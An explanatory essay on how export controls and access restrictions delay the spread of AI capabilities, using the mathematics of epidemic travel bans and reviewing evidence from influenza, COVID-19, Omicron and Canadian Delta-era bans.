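# When delaying the spread of AI capabilities buys useful time

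## What delay means, and why a partial barrier produces it

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from those who had it first to other countries, companies and individuals. Governments and AI developers have tried to slow the diffusion of artificial intelligence in two main ways, through export controls and access restrictions. An export control requires a government licence to send goods, software or services to certain countries or users. The United States applies export controls to the advanced chips that developers use to train AI models. With an access restriction, a developer or government limits who may use or download a model.

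Both measures resemble the travel bans and border closures that governments impose during epidemics. Travel bans have usually delayed a disease's arrival without preventing it. The mathematical reason is simple, and a version of it applies to AI. If controls on AI also delay more than they prevent, the case for each control depends on how much time it gains, what people do with that time, and what drawbacks it has in the meantime.

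### What spreads

An AI capability can spread through chips, weights or methods. Chips largely determine an actor's compute, the amount of calculation available for training or running models. Because chips are physical goods, a government can count them, license their sale and stop at least some of them at a border.

A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training produces. They fit in a file, so anyone who obtains a copy has the whole model without paying to train it. Some developers publish their weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023. Anyone can download, run and modify such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot undo the release. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service.

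Methods are the designs, training recipes and data that turn compute into a capable model. Developers used to publish them freely but now mostly don't. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. Methods still spread when they leak, when employees change companies, and when other researchers have the same idea. A follower can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. This requires only ordinary use of the stronger model, so a follower can reproduce some of a closed model's ability without seeing its weights.

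A chip control limits compute but does not restrict weights or methods. An access restriction keeps the weights with the developer and, if it is strict enough, also makes distillation harder. Neither does much to delay an idea that several laboratories are close to finding independently.

### Delay, lag and prevention

The delay that a control causes is the extra time before a disease or a capability arrives, compared with what would have happened without the control. A lag is the observable time between one group reaching a capability and another group reaching it, whatever the cause. Suppose a follower matches a leading model twelve months after its release, but would have needed only eight months with free access to chips. The lag is twelve months, of which the chip control caused four months of delay. The other eight came from the follower having less money, less experience or a later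 start. People can measure the lag directly but can only estimate the delay, because they can't observe what would have happened without the control, and it is easy to credit the control with the whole lag.

Prevention is the limiting case in which the arrival never comes, or comes so late that nobody any longer minds.

Three further terms come from the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. An adaptation buffer is the time between knowing that a dangerous capability is coming and its becoming widely available. Later diffusion or earlier warning can lengthen it. A fixed-capability target is a policy aim of keeping one given level of ability from spreading, such as the ability to help a novice break into a power grid. A frontier target concerns only the most capable systems of the day, called frontier models, whatever they can do. Chip controls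 suit frontier targets much better than fixed-capability targets. Toner calls them useless for stopping someone from stacking eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands.

### The arithmetic of a leaking border

*A simple explanation for the low impact of border control* (Scalia Tomba and Wallinga, *Mathematical Biosciences*, 2008) shows why stopping most travellers does so little to keep out an infectious disease. The argument relies only on exponential growth.

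Suppose that infections abroad grow at rate r, so that after t days there are I₀·e^(rt) infected people. Each day a small, fixed share of them travels to the country that wants to protect itself. Each infected arrival has some fixed chance of starting a local outbreak that keeps itself going; call an arrival that does so a successful introduction. The expected number of successful introductions per day is then a constant times e^(rt). Adding up the days gives, to a close approximation, another constant times the same exponential:

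M(t) = A·e^(rt)

Here M(t) is the expected number of successful introductions up to day t. If introductions are independent chance events, the probability that none has happened by day t is e^(−M(t)). That probability is close to one while M(t) is tiny and close to zero once M(t) reaches four or five, so the disease typically arrives around the time M(t) passes one.

Now let the government cut travel to a fraction q of its normal level. The expected number of successful introductions falls by the same fraction, and a little algebra turns the reduction into a shift in time:

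q·A·e^(rt) = A·e^(r(t − D)), where D = ln(1/q)/r

The right-hand side is the original curve, moved D days later. Every arrival date that was likely before is now equally likely D days afterwards. Since the doubling time of the epidemic is ln 2/r, the same result reads:

delay = ln(1/q)/r = doubling time × log₂(1/q)

If an epidemic abroad doubles every three days, a 90% cut in travel delays its arrival by about 10 days, a 99% cut by about 20 days and a 99.9% cut by about 30. A 90% cut leaves a tenth as many infected travellers, so their number returns to its old level once the epidemic has grown tenfold, which takes a little over three doublings, or about 10 days.

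Halving travel adds one doubling time of delay, however much traffic there was to begin with. Raising the cut from 90% to 99% removes only a tenth as many trips as the first 90% did, but adds another ten days, the same delay as the first cut. This is why a nearly complete ban can look worthwhile where a merely severe one does not. It also stops the trips that people were most determined to make. The growth rate at the source matters as much as the barrier. If measures abroad stretch the doubling time from three days to six, a 90% cut gives a delay of 20 days instead of ten.

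The formula assumes that the cut comes early. A ban cannot undo introductions that have already succeeded, and with a three-day doubling time, every three days of waiting doubles their expected number. *Introduced cases, spread of infection in a community and travel control measures* (2026) simulated an exporting and an importing community in which all travel stopped at a chosen moment, with 10,000 runs for each combination of settings. When each case in the importing community infected more than one other person on average, the reduction in the share of people who eventually caught the disease dropped rapidly to zero if the stop came after the first few weeks. Faster growth in the exporting community left even less time to act.

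A mathematical proof in *Travel Bans vs. Other Disease Mitigation Measures* (2025) shows why a partial barrier delays an epidemic. Once the infection is established in the second community, it grows there at the same exponential rate as in the first. Later arrivals add cases, but the infections descended from the earliest cases multiply without them. By the time the epidemic in the first community is large enough to notice, a travel restriction prevents only some of the added cases.

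### When a barrier prevents

The shift in time depends on the epidemic abroad continuing to grow until it has made up for the cut. Real outbreaks end when they run out of people to infect or public health measures stop them. The number of successful introductions over an outbreak is therefore finite, and a barrier usually prevents arrival if it keeps the expected number well below one.

If an outbreak would produce 1,000 successful introductions into a country with open borders before it ended, cutting introductions by 99% leaves an expected 10, and the chance that the country avoids the outbreak altogether is e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. A 99.9% cut leaves an expected one, and the chance rises to 37%. A 99.99% cut leaves an expected 0.1, and the chance rises to about 90%. If the source country contains its outbreak at a hundredth of that size, the same 99% cut that almost certainly failed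 against the larger outbreak also gives a 90% chance.

Control at the destination also helps, because it makes an arriving case less likely to start a lasting outbreak. If each case infects fewer than one other person on average, chains of infection die out. *Eliminating COVID-19* (2020) treated whole regions the way epidemiologists usually treat individuals and analyzed how many other regions an infected region goes on to infect. If that number is below one, the disease disappears. The number falls in proportion to travel, and also when a region imposes strict distancing soon after infections begin to grow. A travel cut that would only delay the disease on its own can therefore be enough to eliminate it when combined with local suppression.

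### The same arithmetic for compute

The AI counterpart replaces the growing epidemic with a falling requirement. Suppose that a leading developer reaches some capability using an amount of compute C. A follower has 1/k of that amount. Each year, better methods divide the compute needed for the capability by g, and the follower's own compute multiplies by h. After t years the requirement has fallen to C/g^t and the follower has (C/k)·h^t. The follower can train a model with the capability when the two are equal, which happens when (g·h)^t = k. Solving for t:

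lag = ln k / ln(g·h)

This simple model treats compute as the only obstacle, assumes steady rates, and leaves out theft, published weights and differences in skill. It is useful for showing how the quantities trade off against each other.

With k = 10 and g = 3, a follower whose compute stays constant (h = 1) reaches the capability 2.1 years after the leader. If its compute doubles every year (h = 2), the delay falls to 1.3 years. Cutting the follower's compute by another factor of ten, so that k = 100, only doubles these delays, to 4.2 and 2.6 years. The formula has the same form as the one for travel, with 1/k in place of q and ln(g·h) in place of r, and the same diminishing returns. Each further halving of the follower's compute adds about seven and a half months to the delay when h = 1, and under five months when h = 2.

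The formula gives the follower's total lag, and a control causes only part of it. Suppose the follower would have a third of the leader's compute in an open market, and a chip control reduces this to a tenth. With g = 3 and h = 2, the lag rises from 0.6 to 1.3 years, so the control causes about eight months of delay, or half of the observed lag. A control can also reduce h if it slows the follower's purchases year after year, and the two effects then add up.

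Here too, the follower can be prevented from catching up rather than just delayed. This happens if the compute requirement stops falling and the follower's own compute stops growing before the two changes together have made up a factor of k. At present rates, that is unlikely for k = 10. It is conceivable for someone with a single chip who is trying to train from scratch what a laboratory trained on 100,000 chips, since nobody knows how far the requirement can fall.

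### How fast the requirement falls

The worked figures above use g = 3, but estimates of g from 2025 and 2026 vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 a year, based on a 2024 study. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four earlier estimates into a central rate of about 2.5 a year. Half the weight in that average goes to the falling cost of running models at a fixed score, so the average only partly measures training efficiency.

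Estimates based directly on recent models are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and compared each model's score with its training compute. Its central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold per year. This estimate depends heavily on how much capability extra compute adds, which could be estimated from only three families of Meta's Llama models, and it ranged from 1 to 50 across those families. In February 2026 Anson Ho, the lead author, reviewed the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and gave a best guess of a tenfold fall per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. His guess includes the further training developers do after a model's initial training, which earlier work mostly left out.

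The relevant rate for a follower may be higher still. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, tracked the least compute anyone had yet used to reach each of several successive levels of capability. That minimum fell by a factor of 16 a year in models from 2023 to 2025, taking the median across levels, or about 60 taking a weighted average. Its forecast for the following year is a factor of about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A commenter on LessWrong thought the high figures were overestimates but that 3 was too low, since estimates based on initial training ignore distillation and later refinement. That seems fair, because followers do distil, and a rate that excludes distillation understates how quickly they can catch up.

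The table shows how long a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would wait under each value.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Source of the value | Lag if the follower's compute is constant | Lag if it doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Pooled estimate, Tadepalli | 30 months | 17 months |
| 3 | Worked example above | 25 months | 15 months |
| 6 | Central estimate, Ho and colleagues | 15 months | 11 months |
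| 10 | Best guess, Epoch AI | 12 months | 9 months |
| 20 | Expectation for catch-up, MIRI | 9 months | 7 months |
| 60 | Weighted average for 2023–2025, MIRI | 7 months | 6 months |

Because of the logarithm, the lag varies less than the inputs do. Once the follower's compute is growing, values of g that differ by a factor of 24 give lags that differ by a factor of about three. Still, it is hard to plan around a policy that would gain 17 months under one estimate and 6 under another. Epidemiologists are better placed because they can often estimate a doubling time from the first weeks of case counts.

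Setting h = 2, or doubling every year, is a moderate assumption. The world's installed computing power from Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months, or grown by a factor of 2.3 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A follower that just kept its share of that total would grow slightly faster than h = 2.

There is also reason to think that g is not the same for everybody, because algorithmic progress seems to save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) retrained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most innovations saved less than half of the compute. The large exception was replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer's advantage grew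 with scale, from about 8-fold at the weaker of two performance levels to 29-fold at the stronger one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, the paper accounts for a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, most of it from two innovations whose benefits come at large scale. For a very small training run, the gain might be only 20-fold.

If that is right, small actors have progressed much more slowly than the headline rates, and a chip control delays them for longer than the formula implies. The correction is probably modest for a national champion with a tenth of the leader's compute and large for a hobbyist. However, the experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters and did not test improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks account for much of the measured progress. Extrapolating the results to 2023 budgets also spans several orders of magnitude.

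### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues described the same process in terms of money. In their account, a model's performance depends on how much its developer spends on compute, how many operations each dollar buys, and how much performance those operations yield. As hardware gets cheaper and algorithms become more efficient, the same performance costs less. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

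An improvement of this kind has two effects at once. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. The *performance effect* is that the same spending buys higher performance, so actors who could already afford the old level can now exceed it.

To show both at work, they imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget, and some capability X that none of them can yet reach. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches X first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor has reached a much higher level. With g = 3 and constant compute, the lag formula implies that an actor with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches X 2.1 years after the leader, and one with a thousandth reaches it 6.3 years after.

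Improvements in efficiency bring last year's best model within a small company's reach. Because of this access effect, an attempt to keep a fixed capability from spreading eventually fails. The same improvements also let the leader build a better model, and this performance effect means that an attempt to keep followers behind the frontier can last longer. Limiting a follower's compute can preserve its distance from the leader, even if the follower eventually gains every capability the leader has now.

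Because this account measures budgets in dollars rather than compute, a follower's compute can grow even when its budget stays flat. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that the price performance of AI processors doubles about every two years, so a follower with a flat budget and free access to the market sees its compute grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year. With k = 10 and g = 3, that growth alone shortens the wait from 2.1 years to 1.6. A control on new chips removes this gain, or at least the part that comes from chips above the legal limit.

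The leader's advantage does not last on tasks where performance has a ceiling, because followers reach the ceiling too and the gap closes. For example, software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and further spending on that task brings almost no improvement.

### Where the comparison with disease fails

The largest difference is that a copy of a model's weights does not die out and contains the full capability on the day it arrives. An infected traveller, by contrast, may recover without infecting anyone, and even a successful introduction needs weeks of local growth to produce many cases. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief steals and shares them, the follower's compute deficit no longer determines when it gets the capability.

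Suppose, using invented numbers, that a follower would need 2.1 years to train its own version of a model, and that theft or publication is equally likely at any time, with an average wait of two years. The chance that neither happens within the 2.1 years is only 35%, and the average time before the follower has the capability falls to 1.3 years. Tighter chip controls could never raise that average above two years, because the average delay can't exceed the average wait for a leak. Where a leak is likely, money spent on guarding the weights may therefore add more delay than a stricter limit on chips. Chip limits still matter somewhat after a leak, because an actor with few chips can run only a few copies of a stolen model, or slow ones.

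Toner observes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. The formula for the lag would give a much longer interval if the laptop's owner had to train the model alone. The interval is shorter because someone with far more compute trains a small model, often by distillation, and releases it.

Followers also respond to the barrier. A company that loses its supply of chips has good reason to buy through intermediaries, rent computers abroad, economise on compute or pay for domestic manufacturing, whereas closing an airport does not make a virus breed faster. The control therefore partly determines k, g and h in the model. If a chip control prompted a follower to increase its compute threefold each year instead of twofold, the lag at k = 10 and g = 3 would fall from 1.3 years to just over one, and the faster growth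 would continue for every later capability. Distillation can also save a lot of compute. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from and used 3% of the compute.

But a shortage of chips might also slow a follower's learning, at least about methods that nobody has published. Gundlach and colleagues argue that the most valuable innovations can look unimpressive in small experiments, so researchers without much compute have trouble both finding and using them. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a large state-backed laboratory and everyone else.

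Finally, the frontier keeps moving. By the time a follower in AI reaches a capability a year late, the leader has something better, whereas a disease that reaches a country three weeks late is the same disease everyone else has. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth of compute spending in November 2026 at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If a leader's compute grows fourfold a year and a follower's only doubles, k doubles every year. With g = 3, each year then adds between four and five months to the lag, even though every capability still reaches the follower eventually. The lag stays the same if the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's, and shrinks if it grows faster.

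A travel ban gives a country a one-time delay. A compute control that holds can keep producing a gap at the frontier for as long as compute remains scarce and important. But that continuing gap is of limited help to a government worried about one specific ability, such as designing a pathogen, because it does not further postpone the date when that ability becomes common.

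## Travel bans against influenza and COVID-19

According to the logarithmic formula, a severe travel ban should delay an epidemic by days or weeks, and only a nearly complete one should gain much more. Most estimates for influenza and COVID-19 are also days or weeks, but almost all of them come from simulations, and the evidence for any particular number of days is weak. Three episodes from the COVID-19 pandemic show how governments used the time and how a ban harmed the countries it targeted, which the simulations leave out.

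### Influenza

Before 2020, most research on travel bans concerned influenza. *Evidence of the effectiveness of travel-related measures during the early phase* (Grépin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) describes a systematic review of 23 influenza studies, which concluded that travel restrictions could delay an epidemic but not contain it. International restrictions delayed the spread or the peak by a few days to four months, and restrictions on travel within a country delayed it by about a week. The restrictions reduced new cases by less than 3%.

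The review covered 23 studies published before May 2014. Nineteen were mathematical models, and three were reviews. The table gives some of the simulated delays.

| Cut in travel | Setting | Simulated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of air travel | Spread of H1N1 influenza from Mexico, 2009 | Under 3 days |
| 50% of air travel | A pandemic like that of 1968–69 | 9 days (peak) |
| 90% of air travel | A pandemic like that of 1968–69 | 14 days (peak) |
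| 90% of air travel from affected countries | United Kingdom | 3–4 weeks |
| 99.9% of air travel from affected countries | United Kingdom | Up to 4 months |
| 90% of all travel | Hong Kong | Up to 6 weeks (peak) |
| 99% of all travel | Hong Kong | Up to 12 weeks (peak) |

The simulations used different viruses, places and outcomes, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, cutting travel by less than 70% achieved little, and raising the cut from 90% to 99% or more helped a lot, as the formula predicts.

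Travel restrictions gained less time when the virus spread easily, as measured by the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. Restrictions had little effect once R0 reached about 1.9, and at 2.4 even travel cuts of more than 90% appeared ineffective. They were also less effective when governments waited more than six weeks after the first notification of the epidemic. Cutting air travel by 95% delayed a pandemic's spread across the United States by two to three weeks if it began in Sydney or Hong Kong, but made no difference if it began in London, which has far more flight connections.

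A delay can also do harm. If a travel ban delays a pandemic until the usual influenza season, when the virus spreads more easily, the peak may be higher than it would have been without the ban.

Only one of the 23 studies was a statistical analysis of recorded deaths. In the American winter of 2001–02, when people flew less after the September 11 attacks, influenza deaths peaked about 16 days later than in previous years, and the study linked this delay to the drop in air travel. This is a useful check on the models, but one winter is too little data to separate the effect of air travel from ordinary variation between seasons.

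Reviews differ on what some of the models found. For the Hong Kong model in the last two rows, *Lessons from past pandemics* reports a delay of about three and a half weeks from restricting both air and land travel, and an epidemic at most 10% smaller. The 2014 review reports delays of up to 12 weeks and, in one scenario, half as many infections. Some of the difference may come from which scenarios each review reported.

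### Reviews of the COVID-19 measures

Only about a quarter of countries restricted travel during the H1N1 pandemic of 2009 or the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014. By March 2020 almost every country had restricted travel in response to COVID-19, although the World Health Organization (WHO) had advised against such restrictions when it declared an international emergency on 30 January.

*Can international travel-related control measures contain the spread of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, covers 62 studies that appeared by 13 November 2020. The 31 studies of restrictions on cross-border travel were all modelling studies. Their estimates of how long the restrictions delayed the spread of COVID-19 ranged from less than one day to 85 days. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low, their lowest grade,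 and warned that the true effects were probably substantially different from the estimates.

The 31 models were built to answer different questions about different countries, so the middle of that range is not a good guide to the typical effect. Of the studies of early 2020 that Grépin and colleagues tabulated, one estimated that the closure of Wuhan delayed a major outbreak in Japan by less than a day at the most likely values of R0. Another estimated that Australia's ban on flights from China delayed widespread transmission in Australia by four weeks.

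Grépin and colleagues reviewed 29 studies available by 1 June 2020, 26 of which were modelling studies. The studies consistently found that closing Wuhan cut the number of infected people leaving for other countries by 70–80% for a few weeks. Their findings on what other countries' bans added varied much more. Earlier bans were more effective than later ones.

Later reviews had more studies but reached similar conclusions. *Public health effects of travel-related policies on the COVID-19 pandemic* (Bou-Karroum, Khabsa and colleagues, 2021) included 69 studies, 50 of which were models. *Effectiveness of international border control measures during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Grépin, Aston and Burns, 2023) combined five reviews covering 135 distinct studies. Forty-three of these used observations of real measures, but most of those concerned the screening or quarantine of travellers. Only 12 examined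 travel restrictions, and none examined a complete border closure on its own. An update then in preparation had added 60 studies, and the overall findings had changed little.

Recent publications have not settled the matter either. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* (2025) cites a survey of 94 earlier reviews, only eight of which were rated as deserving moderate to high confidence. That survey rated the certainty of the evidence on travel measures as very low. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* (2026) still describes a lack of consensus about how to run health measures at borders. The most informative work since 2023 uses viral genomes and applies mainly to the bans against new variants.

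### Why models dominate, and what that does to confidence

Measuring a delay requires knowing when the disease would have arrived without the ban. Comparing countries with and without bans would help, but in early 2020 nearly every country imposed some restriction within a few weeks. Many also closed schools, banned gatherings and told people to stay at home around the same time. International travel fell by an estimated 65% in the first half of 2020, but some of that would have happened without bans because people were afraid to travel. Grépin and colleagues' review included only one observational study of international measures, from Hong Kong. It found that the government's measures together had reduced transmission, but it could not isolate the effect of the border restrictions.

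A model avoids this problem by simulating the same epidemic with and without the ban, but the estimated delay depends heavily on the modeller's assumptions. In *Effects of Internal Border Control on Spread of Pandemic Influenza* (2007), adding one day to the time between infection and becoming infectious made the delay 25% to 37% longer. Many models of other countries' COVID-19 bans also left out the closure of Wuhan, so their estimates of the bans' effect included infected travellers whom the Chinese authorities had already stopped. Grépin and colleagues judged that 23 of their 29 studies had a medium or high risk of bias because they did not properly account for other measures.

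Nearly all the models assume exponential growth, so they would find that travel bans delay the spread of almost any virus. Their agreement that bans delay epidemics is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The assumption is sound for the first weeks of an epidemic, however, so it is reasonable to be confident that a severe, early ban gains some time, though usually not much. It is much less certain whether a given ban gained four days or fourteen.

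### The Wuhan travel ban

On 23 January 2020 the Chinese authorities stopped travel into and out of Wuhan, a city of 11 million people. *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread* (Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues, 2020) simulated the effect of this ban with a model that divides the world into more than 3,200 populations around airports and other transport hubs. The model used data on flights, commuting and, for China, mobile phone locations to estimate how many people moved between these populations each day. The paper then estimated the transmission rate that best reproduced the infections other countries had found in travellers from China, which gave an R0 of 2.57 and a doubling time of 4.2 days.

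The model estimates that Wuhan already had about 118,000 infections on the day before the ban, and the rest of mainland China had about 7,500. The ban delayed the epidemic in the rest of the mainland by only three to five days. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* lists similar estimates from other teams, of two and three days. Tian and colleagues report in *An investigation of transmission control measures during the first 50 days* that the virus reached 262 Chinese cities within 28 days.

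The ban had a larger effect abroad, because about 86% of the infected travellers leaving mainland China had come from Wuhan. In early February the mainland exported 77% fewer infections than it would have without the ban. A cut of that size amounts to a delay of about nine days under the logarithmic formula, given a doubling time of 4.2 days. In the model, exports started to climb again within two to three weeks, now mainly from Shanghai, Beijing, Shenzhen and other large cities.

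Chinazzi and colleagues also simulated further restrictions on travel between mainland China and the rest of the world, with and without a fall in transmission inside China. The table shows how many imported cases other countries would be detecting each day by 1 March.

| Cut in travel to and from mainland China | Transmission in China unchanged | Transmission in China 25% lower |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 170 a day | 26 a day |
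| 90% | 35 a day | 5 a day |

A weak travel restriction combined with a modest fall in transmission did better than a 90% travel cut alone, because lower transmission slows the epidemic's growth at the source.

China did reduce transmission sharply. Wuhan and other cities closed public transport and entertainment venues and banned gatherings, and Tian and colleagues credit a combination of such measures with averting hundreds of thousands of infections. The epidemic in Hubei, the province around Wuhan, peaked on 4 February. The drop in transmission probably made the travel ban more valuable than a delay of three to five days suggests. When an epidemic keeps growing, a short delay only moves the same cases to a later date. But if local measures stop the growth on a certain date, places the virus reached later have had less time to accumulate infections and end up with fewer in total. One study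 in Grépin and colleagues' review estimated that without the ban, 347 cities outside Hubei would have had 65% more cases by the end of February.

### The American restrictions of early 2020

From 2 February 2020 the United States refused entry to most foreign nationals who had been in mainland China in the previous 14 days. American citizens, permanent residents and many of their relatives could still enter. The country had already confirmed its first case on 20 January, so the restriction could at best reduce the number of further introductions of the virus.

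There is some evidence that the international restrictions together slowed the virus. *New Phylogenetic Models Incorporating Interval-Specific Dispersal Dynamics Improve Inference of Disease Spread* used differences between viral genomes to estimate how fast the virus moved between regions of the world. The rate fell significantly around 2 February, by which time 34 countries had banned air travel with China. But the closure of Wuhan ten days earlier and the airlines' own cancellations could also explain part of that fall.

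In one model, suspending flights caused an average delay of four to five days worldwide. The delay was longest for places with few connections to China, at about nine days for South America and 11 for Africa. The United States has many connections, both to China and to countries that were importing cases, so its delay was probably toward the lower end. The first version of the Cochrane review found estimates of up to 26 days for international restrictions in general, but many of the models behind them did not account for the closure of Wuhan.

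The United States made poor use of the weeks that followed. In early February the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent its own test to state laboratories, but many could not use it because one component gave unreliable results. The government did not broadly allow other laboratories to use their own tests until 29 February. So for most of the month officials tested few people beyond recent travellers and their contacts, and could not tell whether the virus was spreading in the community. On 26 February, California found an infection with no known link to travel.

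By then the virus was also arriving from elsewhere. Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that around 100 infected travellers from mainland China had reached other countries undetected by 1 February, enough to start several outbreaks. Large outbreaks appeared in Italy, Iran and South Korea in the second half of February, but the United States did not restrict travel from most of Europe until mid-March. A single introduction of the virus to Boston spread at a conference in late February and eventually led to hundreds of thousands of cases.

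It is hard to know how much better the country would have done with working tests. A few extra days are enough to distribute tests that already exist or to trace the contacts of a few dozen cases, but they help little if a basic tool is still missing. Testing and screening also focused on travellers from China, perhaps because of the restriction, while infections were arriving from other countries.

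### The Omicron bans

Scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified the Omicron variant by sequencing viral genomes in late November 2021. Within days, the United Kingdom restricted travel from 11 southern African countries, and the United States barred most noncitizens who had recently been in any of eight countries in the region. The CDC explained in *SARS-CoV-2 B.1.1.529 (Omicron) Variant* (2021) that the American policy was meant to delay the variant's introduction and spread while the country strengthened its public health measures.

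*Investigation of an international water polo tournament in Czechia* concluded that Omicron had been circulating in Europe for several weeks before South Africa identified it on 24 November. The first known Omicron infections in Belgium and Switzerland led investigators to the tournament, held in Brno on 12–14 November. They traced infections to players from the Belgian, Swiss and German teams, none with a direct link to South Africa.

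England has the most detailed record of Omicron's arrival. *Genomic assessment of invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1* (Tsui, McCrone and colleagues, 2023) compared 115,622 Omicron genomes from around the world, about 42% of them from England. Because the virus mutates as it spreads, the researchers could group the English genomes into family trees and estimate when each group's ancestor entered the country. They found at least 6,455 separate introductions. About 70% of these appeared in the data as a virus from a single infected person, with no sampled descendants.

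The eight largest family trees accounted for more than 60% of the English genomes, and six of the eight began with arrivals before the restrictions took effect on 26 November. Three may have begun before 15 November, when a South African laboratory noticed the first sign of an unusual variant. If so, no ban imposed after the variant's discovery could have stopped those three.

The virus also kept arriving during the ban. Tsui and colleagues estimated that 399 introductions leading to local spread occurred before the restrictions ended on 15 December, only 29 of them before 26 November. The other 370 occurred while the restrictions were in force, many from countries the ban did not cover, such as the United States, which soon became an important source. The 399 introductions were about 6% of the total but led to roughly 80% of the Omicron infections reported in England up to the end of January.

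The ban may have gained some time despite these figures. Tsui and colleagues did not design their study to measure the ban's effect, and the introductions that a ban prevents leave no genomes to count. Without the restrictions, more infected travellers might have come directly from southern Africa in the first days. But any delay must have been short, because Omicron was already the dominant variant in the United Kingdom when the ban ended.

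Even a few days of delay had some value that December. England was speeding up its booster vaccinations, so each extra day let more people get a booster before they were exposed to the virus. It also introduced mask rules and advice to work from home on 8 December.

Other countries were late as well. *Cryptic spread of SARS-CoV-2 undermined targeted travel restrictions* (Gangavarapu, Abdo and colleagues, 2025) examines countries with good genome sequencing and many passengers from the place where a variant first appeared. Omicron had entered these countries a median of 10 days before they restricted travel, and Delta, an earlier variant first detected in India, more than a month before. The researchers also sequenced 535 viruses from one Iraqi city and found that Delta had reached Iraq about three months before the country banned travel from India. Early arrivals from neighbouring countries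 also contributed to its spread. The sample covers less than 0.01% of Iraq's cases, so Delta may have arrived even earlier.

### The penalty for reporting

The bans harmed the southern African countries whose scientists had warned the rest of the world about Omicron. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in detecting variants. According to *The evolving SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in Africa*, infected travellers also brought Omicron into South Africa at the end of 2021, mostly from the United Kingdom, the United States or Botswana.

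Border measures can do great economic damage in sub-Saharan Africa. Grépin, Aston and Burns cite evidence that cross-border and informal trade makes up 40% of the region's economic output and about 56% of its employment. But the Omicron bans lasted only weeks and mainly affected air travel, so their cost fell more on tourism and business travel than on local trade.

The bans may do greater harm in the next outbreak. The commentary *Omicron* includes critics' fear that the bans would make other countries hesitate to report new variants. Such hesitation would shorten the time a country has to prepare between the warning and the variant's arrival, which in AI policy is Toner's adaptation buffer. Suppose a ban postpones arrival by a week. If fear of bans makes the next country report its discovery a week later, the buffer is no longer than it would be without bans. If the report is two weeks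 late, the buffer is a week shorter.

So far this argument rests on incentives, not on direct evidence that any government has withheld a discovery because of the Omicron bans. Such evidence would be hard to find, since a government that stays silent has no reason to explain why. Compensating countries that report variants could reduce the problem, as could applying restrictions to every country where a variant is likely to be circulating.

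### When bans did better

The best evidence in favour of travel bans comes from Canada. In *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions*, McLaughlin, Montoya and colleagues (2025) studied the country's flight bans and extra screening against five variants. They used cases in the source country and travel volume to estimate how many introductions to expect without each measure, then compared this with the number inferred from viral genomes. Together the measures may have prevented about 995 introductions, 971,000 cases and 561 deaths. Most of the benefit came from suspending flights from India in April 2021, during the Delta wave.

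The ban on flights from India came at a favourable time. Cases in India were growing exponentially, and Delta was still rare in Canada and most other countries, so flights from India accounted for a large share of the risk of importing it. Canada was in the middle of its first vaccination campaign, so a few weeks' delay let many people get a first or second dose before Delta became common.

The estimate of 971,000 cases is probably too high, and the researchers call it an upper bound if their assumptions fail. It amounts to nearly 1,000 cases for each introduction prevented. The researchers assumed that the prevented introductions would have spread about as widely as those that occurred. The English data on Omicron suggest otherwise, since early introductions grew into large family trees while later ones mostly stayed small. A ban that starts after a variant has entered the country mainly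 prevents later introductions. Preventing 321,000 cases, the lower end of the researchers' range, would still be a substantial benefit, but that estimate depends on the same assumption.

*The influence of cross-border mobility on the COVID-19 epidemic in Nordic countries* (2024) reached compatible conclusions from a model of four neighbouring countries. Travel between them affected the spread only when the destination had few new infections, the source had many, and enough people crossed the border.

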